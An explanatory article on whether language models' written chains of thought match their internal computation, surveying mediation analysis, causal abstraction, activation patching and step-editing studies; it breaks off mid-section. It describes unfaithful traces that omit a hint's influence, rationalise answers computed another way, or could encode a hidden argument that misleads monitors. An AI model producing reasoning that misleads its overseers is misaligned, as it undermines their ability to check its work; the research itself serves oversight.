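# Whether a language model's internal computation matches the structure of its written chain of thought

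## What it means for computation to match written reasoning

A language model is a neural network that continues text. When given an arithmetic or logic problem, it often writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are called its chain of thought, or trace. They imply a structure, because some depend on the results of others. The network's computation also has a structure, determined by which internal quantities affect which others. Whether the two structures match is a question about cause and effect inside the network. Reading the trace cannot answer it, because different internal computations can produce the same text.

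People read a model's chain of thought to check for errors and signs of harmful intent. If the model's computation follows different steps from the written ones, a chain of thought that looks sound gives less assurance than it appears to.

Almost all the evidence on the question comes from arithmetic, logic and lookup tasks, and from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 70 billion parameters.

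### How a transformer writes a trace

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. A fifty-token chain of thought therefore takes fifty runs, and the model generates the answer that follows in the same way.

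A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds an update to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, or hidden state.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. It gives each earlier token a weight based on how well that token's vector fits the current token's vector, then adds a weighted mixture of information from the earlier positions to the current one. The feed-forward network processes each position separately.

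When a model is about to write the result of a sum, its attention can reach both the question and the steps it has already written, because both are earlier text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes attention heads (the separate units of attention within a layer) that fetch interim results from the written steps. In a counting task, one such head attends to "Step 4" as the model writes "Step 5", so the text serves as an external memory. But another head may be fetching the original numbers from the question at the same moment, and the text would be the same either way.

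A model can complete some calculations only by writing out intermediate steps. Within a single run of the network, information moves up the layers and never back down, so a calculation with more consecutive stages than the network has layers cannot finish before the next token comes out. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token is fed back in at the bottom layer. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, calls the written tokens a "bottleneck" because each stage of a long calculation must pass its results to the next through them. But Pan and colleagues collect studies in which models answer two-step lookup questions without writing any steps. The earlier layers find the linking fact and the later layers use it. A two-step sum may well fit inside a single run in the same way.

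### A written graph, and three claims about it

Take a problem of that size. Someone has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones; how many raspberries is that? The model writes that 6 × 20 = 120, and then that 120 + 67 = 187. (The numbers come from an experiment in which Tan edited steps of this kind.) The trace implies a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead round in a circle:

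- 6 and 20 → 120
- 120 and 67 → 187

This is the written graph, and the arrows it lacks matter as much as the four it has. No arrow runs directly from 6 or 20 to 187, so if we hold 120 fixed, changing either number in the question should not change the total. The internal graph is the corresponding map of dependencies in the network, as far as anyone can measure them.

The claim that a trace matches the computation can mean three things. The weakest is that the answer depends on the trace, so a different trace would sometimes have led to a different answer. A stronger claim is that each step carries forward the content it states, so when the model writes "120", later tokens use it as the number 120. The strongest is that the dependencies among steps in the computation are exactly those in the written trace.

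A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when its internal computation has a different structure. Suppose the written reasoning multiplies 6 by 20 to get 120, then adds 67 to get 187. To write the total, the network takes 67 and the instruction to add from the second written step, but multiplies the 6 and 20 in the question again. Deleting the written reasoning changes the answer, so the answer does depend on it. But the text derives 187 from the written 120, while the network derives it directly from the question's 6 and 20. If the written 120 is changed to 206, the model still writes 187. A test that only checks whether the written reasoning affects the answer would miss this mismatch.

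A model's answer can also depend on its written reasoning even when the text doesn't describe the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which adding meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had failed before, particularly after training designed for it. The paper also gives the example of a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, when it adds up the perimeter. The break between steps is visible in that text, but it wouldn't be if a model silently recomputed 120 and got 120 again.

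### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis puts a number on dependence. A cause can act on an outcome directly or by way of something in between, the mediator. Here the question is the cause, the answer is the outcome and the trace is the mediator. Write x for the raspberry question, c for its trace up to the last equals sign, and Y(x, c) for the number the model writes next. Now let the clusters hold 30 raspberries instead of 20. The new question x′ has its own trace c′, with 180 as the intermediate result and 247 as the total. Three differences follow:

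- total effect = Y(x′, c′) − Y(x, c) = 247 − 187 = 60
- direct effect = Y(x′, c) − Y(x, c), which pairs the new question with the old trace
- indirect effect = Y(x, c′) − Y(x, c), which pairs the old question with the new trace

A model that works only from the trace has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 60, and one that ignores the trace has the reverse. In practice, researchers usually measure the probability of a particular answer and average over many questions. The definitions come from Judea Pearl. Vig and colleagues (2020) applied them to the inside of a language model in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a component of the network as the mediator. They changed the gender of a word in the input and measured how much of the resulting change in the model's gender bias flowed through that component.

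An indirect effect of 60 shows little more than that the model's answer depends on the written steps. Switching from c to c′ replaces all of those steps at once, so the model might have used the 180 at the end of the first step, as the written graph requires, or it might have taken the 30 from "6 × 30" and multiplied again.

An indirect effect of zero also doesn't prove that the model ignores the trace in an ordinary run. The network may be able to reach the answer through either the question or the trace alone (overdetermination). In an ordinary run both routes lead to 187. Pairing the old question with the new trace makes them lead to different answers, so the experiment shows only which route determines the output when the two conflict.

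### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Researchers intervene on activations to study what the network represents at a single step. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from an earlier run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output.

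*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-specialists, illustrates activation patching with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. A shift towards "Paris" shows that this activation was enough, in that setting, to carry the difference between the two prompts. According to *PatchLens*, no change means that the information lay elsewhere. That inference may not hold if the network has spare routes. Barez and colleagues point to the "Hydra effect", in which another route takes over when an experimenter blocks one, so an activation can matter in normal operation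 and still show no effect when patched.

Patching is a much more precise test when the researcher has a graph and can use it to predict the new answer. This is an interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the term as another name for activation patching, but in *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use "patching" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors. An interchange intervention runs a causal model on one input, the base, while fixing chosen variables at the values they would have had under another input, the source. Researchers can perform it on both a network and a graph such as the raspberry one, which lets them compare the two.

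### The causal abstraction condition

Geiger and colleagues start from two causal models. The low-level model L is the network, with all its activations. The high-level model H is the proposed algorithm, which here is the written graph together with the rule that its first result is a product and its second a sum. An alignment assigns a set of activations in L to each variable in H and translates their values into values of that variable. In the raspberry example, the alignment might match the variable whose value is 120 with the activations at the written "120" in some range of layers. Because the number occurs twice in the trace, the set has to include the activations at both places. Otherwise, the network can still use the occurrence that the experimenter didn't change.

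H is then an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i)).

"Solve" means running the model and recording the values of its variables. The function ω turns an intervention on activations into the matching intervention on the graph, and τ turns the resulting state of the network into values on the graph. In words, the graph's output under an intervention equals the model's output under the matching intervention.

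The raspberry problem shows what this demands. Let the source be a second problem with 2 clusters of 103 raspberries and 5 loose ones, so that its intermediate result is 206 and its answer 211. On the graph, the intervention sets the intermediate variable to 206. The numbers 6 and 20 no longer affect it, 67 is still in place, and the total becomes 206 + 67 = 273. On the network, the experimenter runs the second problem, saves the activations at its written "206", runs the raspberry problem, and puts the saved activations where those of "120" would have been. The condition holds for this intervention if the model now writes 273, a number that is the answer to neither problem. Other outcomes tell against the proposed match in different ways:

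| What the network does when it writes the total | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Adds 67 to the number that the intermediate step carries | 273 |
| Works out the total again from the question | 187 |
| Takes the second problem's whole answer from the swapped activations | 211 |

One intervention that produces 273 is weak evidence about the model in general. Geiger and colleagues therefore use interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions on which the graph and the network give the same output. If the base and source inputs are always identical, this measures only whether the two give the same answers, and any model that does the arithmetic correctly would pass, however it does it. Testing the graph's missing arrows requires separate interventions that hold the activations for 120 fixed while changing the 6 or the 20 in the question, to see whether the result is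 still 187.

Geiger and colleagues construct a toy case that shows how much work it takes to check the full condition. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match, then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, and used a program to check that the network satisfies the condition exactly. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 possible inputs, but the check requires a base input and a separate source input for each of the two results, which gives 81³ combinations, more than half a million. A language model has too many combinations to test them all, so the accuracy is estimated from a sample.

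A further difficulty arises when a network is trained on the same task instead of having its weights set by hand, because whether it follows the algorithm cannot be told from its weights. Earlier work by the same group found that a trained network can follow the algorithm, but detecting this required learning a rotation of its activations into new coordinates and performing the interchange there. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the graph or the alignment is wrong. The dependency may be absent, or it may be present in a place or form that the experimenter did not target. The intervention may also have changed how the network computes its answer.

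### Whether a trace explains the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning describes the computation that produced the answer. It differs from correctness, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues define a faithful trace as a correct causal abstraction of the underlying computation, and hold that current traces do not meet that standard reliably enough to count as explanations without further checks. They propose four criteria. The steps should be causally relevant, so that negating one would change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning. The trace should be complete, disclosing the critical causes. It should also be sound by the norms of good reasoning. The first version of the paper, from 2025, made procedural correctness part of the definition of faithfulness, but the 2026 version no longer strictly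 requires soundness.

Their main reason for doubt is that a transformer works along many routes in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text and can report at most some of them. They also worry about how much others rely on the trace. They had the language model GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and in 217 of them a method or a safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the computation.

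Much of the evidence cited against the faithfulness of written reasoning comes from hint tests. An experimenter adds a suggested answer to the question, and the model switches to that answer without mentioning the suggestion in its trace. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that such tests mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones, since any account of a distributed computation in ordinary language has to leave things out. In their experiments on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the standard hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. They then used a Stanford professor's reported opinion as the hint and measured its indirect effect, which passes through the trace, and its direct effect, which does not. Traces that did not mention the professor still carried part of the hint's influence in every model and on every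 set of questions. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the three question sets in Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two in Gemma-3-4B. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, only that failing to mention a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful.

The language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the "silent" traces may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and found the same results, but they did not repeat the mediation analysis this way. A more important problem is that we would also expect an indirect effect if the hint led the model to make up an argument for the suggested option, and that argument then influenced the answer. The trace would be a real cause of the answer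 but a poor account of why the model gave it. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that a causal trace need not be faithful, although they prefer it to one whose steps have no effect.

In graph terms, an unmentioned hint is an internal arrow missing from the text, though the arrows that the text does show may all be real. Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to report every internal operation either, so the dispute is about which omissions are serious, and that depends partly on what the reader wants the trace for. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggested that they might. Barez and colleagues also favour keeping traces for monitoring, where some sign of bad intent in the text can be enough.

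Many experiments test whether the answer is a function of the trace alone, so that the question affects the answer only through the trace. A more basic objection, from nostalgebraist, is that this property, mediation, is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It is not sufficient because the answer might depend on the trace in a way that a reader would not expect. For example, a trace could argue openly for A because of B, while its wording encoded a hidden argument for A because of C. The trace would then mislead readers even though the answer depended entirely on it.

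A trace can match the computation even if the answer does not depend on the written text, because trace and answer can have a common cause. Suppose the network multiplies 6 by 20 and adds 67 while it is still processing the question, then writes out those two steps and gives the total it already had. Editing the written 120 would not change the answer, but the trace would still accurately record how the network reached 187. Barez and colleagues would fail this trace, since they require the conclusion to depend on the written reasoning. Under the causal abstraction condition, the result depends on where the intermediate variable is aligned. If it is aligned to the written "120", the interchange yields 187 and the match fails. If it is aligned to the activations at the end of the question, where the network first computed the product, the interchange can yield 273. The written graph would then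 describe the computation correctly, but the computation would have happened before the model wrote its first step.

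## Editing the text of the steps

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a written step is to change the step and see what happens to the answer. In the raspberry problem, an experimenter lets the model write "6 × 20 = 120", replaces 120 with 206, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. As with the interchange intervention, the model should answer 273 if it follows the written graph and 187 if it goes back to the question. The method doesn't require access to the network's activations, so it also works on models that companies offer only through an interface.

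Experiments of this kind differ in two ways that affect how to interpret their results. After the edit, the experimenter may let the model continue writing steps or require an answer immediately. The experimenter may also count any change in the answer, or only a change to the value that the graph predicts.

### Early tests on whole traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's written steps and counted any change in its answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant wrote the rest of the trace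 from that point. They reasoned that if the answer stayed the same despite these edits, the model had probably settled on it before writing the steps.

Each test is summarised by the area above a curve that plots how often the altered trace led to the original answer against how much of the trace came before the cut or mistake. An area of 0 means the alteration never changed the answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the area was 0.44 for cuts and 0.52 for mistakes. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it was 0.02 for cuts and 0.07 for mistakes. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on three science sets. How much the models relied on the trace had little to do with how much it improved their accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the area was the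 second largest on both tests, after AQuA. On most tasks, larger models relied on their traces less.

One of their examples shows how little a changed answer reveals about structure. In the question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The altered trace replaces 24% with 20%, and the model correctly calculates 6%. That is not among the options, and the model picks 4.67%, one of the two closest. The answer would also have counted as changed if the mistake had merely led the model to pick another option at random. Researchers still use such all-or-nothing measures. In one of their tests, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots and classed the original trace as faithful if the answer changed.

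### Predicting the new answer

Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, made the test stricter by calculating what the answer should become after an edit. The raspberry problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Tan chose 27 of its problems for which three models of the time had all written fully correct traces. For each trace, Tan drew a causal model with a node for every number in the question, every intermediate result and the answer. Tan then set each node except the answer to about ten new values. An intervention succeeded if the language model's final answer matched the causal model's. PaLM Bison passed on the raspberry problem. When Tan replaced 120 with 206, it wrote that 206 + 67 = 273.

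| Model | Success on numbers in the question | Success on intermediate results | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 60.3% | 83.0% |
| Cohere Command | 66.5% | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| PaLM Bison | 81.1% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Only the scores for intermediate results test the written steps. When Tan changed a number in the question, the model wrote a new trace, so a success shows that the model can solve the altered problem but doesn't test the arrows missing from the written graph. To test those arrows, Tan would have had to change the 6 or the 20 and keep the written 120, but the models had trouble continuing from traces cut in the middle of an equation.

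If the models had ignored their written results, the scores for intermediate results would have been close to zero, so the text clearly influenced them. The failures are harder to interpret. Cohere Command failed just as often on altered questions, where there was no edited step to ignore, so many of its failures may be arithmetic errors. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate of the three on GSM8K overall, but it followed edited steps least. In many of its failures, it continued as if the new value were not there. In others, it wrote that there had been a mistake, restored the correct number and continued from that. Tan's score counts both as failures, although the model must have processed the edited number to reject it in the second case.

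### Structures that a program can execute

With ordinary text, somebody has to judge what a trace implies. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a program can do this. The model first writes a structure M, such as a marking rubric filled in with "true" and "false", and then its answer y. A fixed function C computes the answer that M implies, for example by adding up the marks. The experimenters then replace M with an edited version M\*, leave the question alone, and obtain a new answer y\*. They define two measures of faithfulness:

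- F_ID is the share of problems with C(M) = y.
- F_strong is the share with both C(M) = y and C(M\*) = y\*.

F_ID measures how often the model's answer agrees with its own structure. F_strong also requires the answer to follow the structure after an edit, so it cannot be higher than F_ID. The difference between them is the share of problems on which the answer agreed with the model's own structure but did not follow the edited one.

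Somov and colleagues tested 12 models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. Averages over all 12 look like this (the gaps come from unrounded figures):

| Task | Structure the model writes | F_ID | F_strong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC: checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact: checking statements against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% | 7 |
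| CRUXEval: predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 46% | 23% | 24 |

The gap on TabFact is small because the models' answers were seldom consistent with their own queries, even before any edits. The largest model had the largest gap on CRUXEval, the task most like an ordinary chain of thought. Qwen3-235B's answers were consistent with its own record of the program on 74% of problems, but met the stricter condition on only 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at code compute the output directly from the program, without using the record. F_ID can't distinguish the two routes, because the record and the program give the same output until someone edits the record.

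The models also followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. A model that took its answer directly from the structure should follow both equally often. However, the problems where the model's original structure was wrong are probably harder, which could explain some of the difference.

Part of the gap may arise because the models have difficulty computing C, rather than because they bypass the structure. When they could pass the structure to a tool that computed C, the gap fell below three points in most cases. But this test is easier, because the model only has to copy the edited structure into the tool, which then derives the answer. The result shows that models can read the edit and pass it on, but not whether they would base their own answer on it.

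Another possible reason for the gap is that the standard prompt includes no warning that the structure may have been changed. When a rubric conflicts with the student's answer, it is then somewhat reasonable for the model to rely on the answer. To test this explanation, Somov and colleagues told the models to treat the structure as the highest authority. F_strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC, so a misunderstanding about which source has authority doesn't explain the gap in general.

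In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to models that write their steps as a graph. They trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to produce a list of nodes, each of which is either a constant or an operation with named inputs. A program can execute the list, so nobody has to infer the written graph from prose. They first trained the models to imitate example graphs, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs, to reward valid graphs, correct answers and agreement between the two.

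After this training, average F_strong rose from 44.0% with imitation alone to 48.2% on iGSM (computer-generated arithmetic problems), from 21.4% to 40.2% on MATH (competition problems), and from 49.4% to 52.4% on ProofWriter (logic problems). Because the training rewarded agreement directly, these results show what training can achieve, not how ordinary traces behave. Even with this reward, the models failed the test on about half the problems or more.

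On a fourth dataset, GSM8K+, F_strong was exactly zero for all four models, with or without reinforcement learning. Senatorov and colleagues built GSM8K+ by redefining addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately for each GSM8K problem and stating the new definitions in the prompt. This kept the structure of each solution but made the original answer wrong. Executing Qwen3-4B's graph gave the right answer on 44.3% of problems, while the model's stated answer was right on 0.2% and matched the original GSM8K answer on 42.0%.

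Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the models build a sound graph but take their answer from memory. The results would also fit a model that worked through its own graph with ordinary arithmetic, since it would reach the original answers about as often as its graphs were correct. In that case the answer would depend on the graph, but the model would be applying the wrong rules to it. F_strong cannot distinguish these explanations, because it is zero whenever the answer disagrees with the graph before the edit, whatever the model does afterwards.

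### Scoring one step at a time

An answer either changes or doesn't, but a model's confidence in it can shift by degrees. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this to score individual steps. They corrupt one step, turning "15 × 2 = 30" into "15 × 2 = 32", for instance, delete everything after it, and ask how much of the model's confidence in the correct answer has gone. The calculation starts from logits, the raw scores that a network gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities:

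LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD with the clean trace − LD with the corrupted trace) / |LD with the clean trace|

Normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) measures how much a corruption reduces the correct answer's lead. Dividing by S, the typical spread of a model's logits, makes models with different scales comparable. An NLDD of 100 means that the corruption removed the entire lead, 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative value means that the model became more confident.

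Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 traces per task. PrOntoQA, one of the tasks, consists of deductions about invented creatures.

| Model | NLDD on GSM8K | NLDD on PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, and corrupting its written steps made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the steps on this task were a rationalisation of an answer Gemma had computed another way.

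This conclusion is less certain because Ye and colleagues compare a complete clean trace with a corrupted one that contains an error and also stops early. The score therefore mixes the effect of the error with the effect of losing the later steps. A low score may only mean that the steps before the corrupted step were already enough, as they acknowledge, and a high score may come from the missing steps rather than the error. They also report a "reasoning horizon", a point 70–85% of the way through a trace after which steps contribute little. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, however, the effect was greatest at the last of the 16 steps.

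Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, avoid the mismatch in length by ending both versions of the trace at the step being tested. They add small random amounts to that step's numbers in one version, then prompt the model for its final answer immediately in both. They run this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered.

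The second round deals with a form of overdetermination. In a post explaining the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish "and" steps, which determine the answer only together with earlier ones, from "or" steps, where either the step or its predecessors would be enough. A line that checks an earlier result is an "or" step. Altering the check alone may change nothing, because the earlier result still stands, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. The True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

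TTS = ½ × (|effect of altering the step, earlier steps intact| + |effect of altering the step, earlier steps altered|)

Each effect is the change in the probability of the answer the model gives after its full trace. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a real effect "true thinking" and steps with almost none "decorative". On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those of Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those of Nemotron3-Super-120B. Their eleven models range up to 1.1 trillion parameters, much larger than the models in most work on the subject. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the average score for a 7-billion-parameter model was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. Some steps where a model says it is checking its work were also decorative. In the earlier experiments that the post describes, about 12% of these steps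 in a Qwen-2.5 model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005.

"Decorative" is too strong a word for a low-scoring step. The score measures only how much a step contributes to an answer the model must give immediately. Early in a long problem, the model may be unable to reach the answer yet, whether the step is right or wrong. Both probabilities are then close to zero, and the step scores as decorative even if everything later builds on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average.

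A pruning experiment gives their interpretation some support. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from the traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B largely preserved its accuracy on MATH, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the model doesn't need the text of the low-scoring steps once the trace is complete. But it wrote the remaining steps while the deleted ones were still in its context, and the remaining steps may contain the same results.

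### Unchanged answers and repaired errors

If a model's answer stays the same after a step is edited, the model may never have used the step, or it may have corrected the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) separated these cases by reading what the models wrote next. They inserted wrong numbers into the traces of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on arithmetic word problems, and classified the continuations by hand. In one example, three spiders have "3 × 8 = 22" legs. If the model writes that it has made a mistake and redoes the multiplication, Yee and colleagues call the recovery faithful. If it continues from "22 legs" and gives a total of 24 without comment, they call the recovery unfaithful.

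Only the silent recovery is evidence that the computation differs from the written graph, because the text derives 24 from 22 and the network cannot have done so. An open correction adds a step that derives 24 from 3 and 8, and the computation may well match that step.

Yee and colleagues also compared errors of 1 with errors of 101. All three models recovered more often from the large errors. With these errors, GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while silent recoveries rose sharply in the other two models. So a silent recovery doesn't prove that the written number had no influence, because how often silent recoveries occurred in these models depended on how wrong the number was.

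Models trained to reason at length repair errors much more reliably. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them had solved. They altered each trace in seven ways at five different points, and had the model continue eight times from each. One alteration was a plausible but wrong step written by another model. On the logic problems they inserted up to five of these, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, and measured how often the final answer was still correct:

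| Model | After one wrong step | After five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |

These errors are easier to repair than Tan's because the wrong step is added to the model's correct steps, which the model can still read. Tan instead changed a result and deleted everything after it.

Much of the repair is visible in the text. After a false statement about the multiples of nine, for example, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right". A classifier labelled about 15% of sentences in unaltered traces as expressing doubt. The share jumped immediately after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. A wrong step also made the rest of the trace 9–32% longer in eight of the nine models. The edit therefore affected what the models computed even when it did not change the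 answer. A model that corrects nearly every error would appear to ignore its trace under the rules of Tan or of Somov and colleagues. Researchers can learn little from a reasoning model's final answer after an edit unless they also read the continuation.

### Changed answers

A changed answer can mislead too, because an edit may alter more than the content of a step. Von Recum and colleagues tried seven alterations, one of which had another model reword the trace so far without changing its steps. A language model judged 92–98% of the rewordings equivalent to the originals. Yet rewording reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including those that introduced wrong steps. The reworded traces expressed less doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, most of them writing much less. Rewording left the written graph unchanged, so a changed answer here is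 not evidence about the graph's arrows. Lanham and colleagues found no such loss when they paraphrased the traces of their 2023 model, so the effect may be particular to models that depend on phrases like "wait" to correct themselves. Either way, an experimenter who changes a number should also test a version that changes only the wording.

An exact match with the predicted answer rules out this kind of accident, but it doesn't show how the model computed its original answer. When an experimenter replaces 120 with 206, the network recomputes every later activation, and each one can depend on the new number. An answer of 273 shows that a model which reads "206" there will add 67 to it. It doesn't show whether the model relied on the written 120 or on the question's numbers in the original run, because either would have led to the same answer. The model may also just be continuing the document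 consistently, as it would if somebody else had written the steps.

A text edit also cannot show which activations carried the number, because changing the word changes both the network's input and its activations at that position. Experimenters can separate the two by leaving the text unchanged and replacing only the activations at the written step.

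## Replacing the activations of the written steps

When researchers patch the written "120" in the raspberry problem, they leave the text "6 × 20 = 120" unchanged but replace the activations at "120" with activations from another run. Later tokens that attend to the number then attend to the replacements. Researchers use such patches in two main ways. Some replace the activations of the whole trace and measure how much the model's confidence in the answer drops. Others replace the activations of one step with those of a different step, and work out in advance what the new answer should be.

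### Patching the whole trace

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned the first approach into an index. They gave a model two versions of a prompt, one with reasoning between the question and the answer and one without. They then repeated the run with reasoning, but at one layer they overwrote the activations of all the reasoning tokens with activations from the other run. The measure is how far this lowers the log-probability of a reference answer y. Overwriting activations anywhere can upset a network, so they also patched an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning and averaged over several such choices. For each layer they calculated:

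- Δ_trace = max(0, log P(y) − log P(y with the reasoning tokens patched))
- Δ_control = max(0, log P(y) − log P(y with random other tokens patched))
- CMI = max(0, Δ_trace − Δ_control) / (Δ_trace + Δ_control)

The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) runs from 0 to 1. To keep numerical noise from producing high scores, the index is set to 0 when the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and its denominator is never allowed to fall below 0.001. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 1.5 and the control patch lowers it by 0.5, the index is (1.5 − 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Drops of 0.015 and 0.005 would also give 0.5. So the index measures how specific the damage is to the reasoning tokens, and depends little on how large the damage is.

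They tested eleven models on 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions each require several facts. Six of the eleven are shown here, with the index averaged over all layers:

| Model | Mean index | Layers with an index above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
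| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

In most models the effect appeared in only a few layers. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times its size, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning. They interpret scores near zero as a possible sign that a model bypasses the written reasoning.

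The average may also be low because attention has already copied the information from the reasoning tokens to later ones by the upper layers, so patching the reasoning tokens there has little effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues make this point, and say that a low index at one layer need not mean a complete bypass.

The prompts are a bigger problem, because the models didn't write the reasoning in them. For StrategyQA, the reasoning consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step" and the answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the index was zero or close to it on all ten questions tested, but the only "reasoning" in those prompts was the sentence "Let's think step by step", so the answer had no steps to depend on. The GSM8K prompts did contain worked solutions. With these, DialoGPT-large, a model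 built for conversation, had an index of 0 on five of 20 problems and as high as 0.87 on another.

The patch is also crude because it copies activations by token position. The prompt without reasoning is much shorter, so the activations copied onto a reasoning token come from an unrelated part of that prompt. Two of the eleven models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, also have identical results in every column, including the number of layers, which suggests a copying error. The index is a reasonable idea, but these scores are weak evidence about whether models use the steps they write.

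### Separating the route through the trace from the direct route

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, studied traces that the models wrote themselves, and used attention masks and gradients instead of patches. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and ask how much of the information that determines A travels from P through C, and how much goes directly from P to A. They set three requirements for a faithful trace:

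- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. The entropy H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the trace is known.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. The mutual information I is what the prompt would add about the answer for somebody who already knows the trace.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

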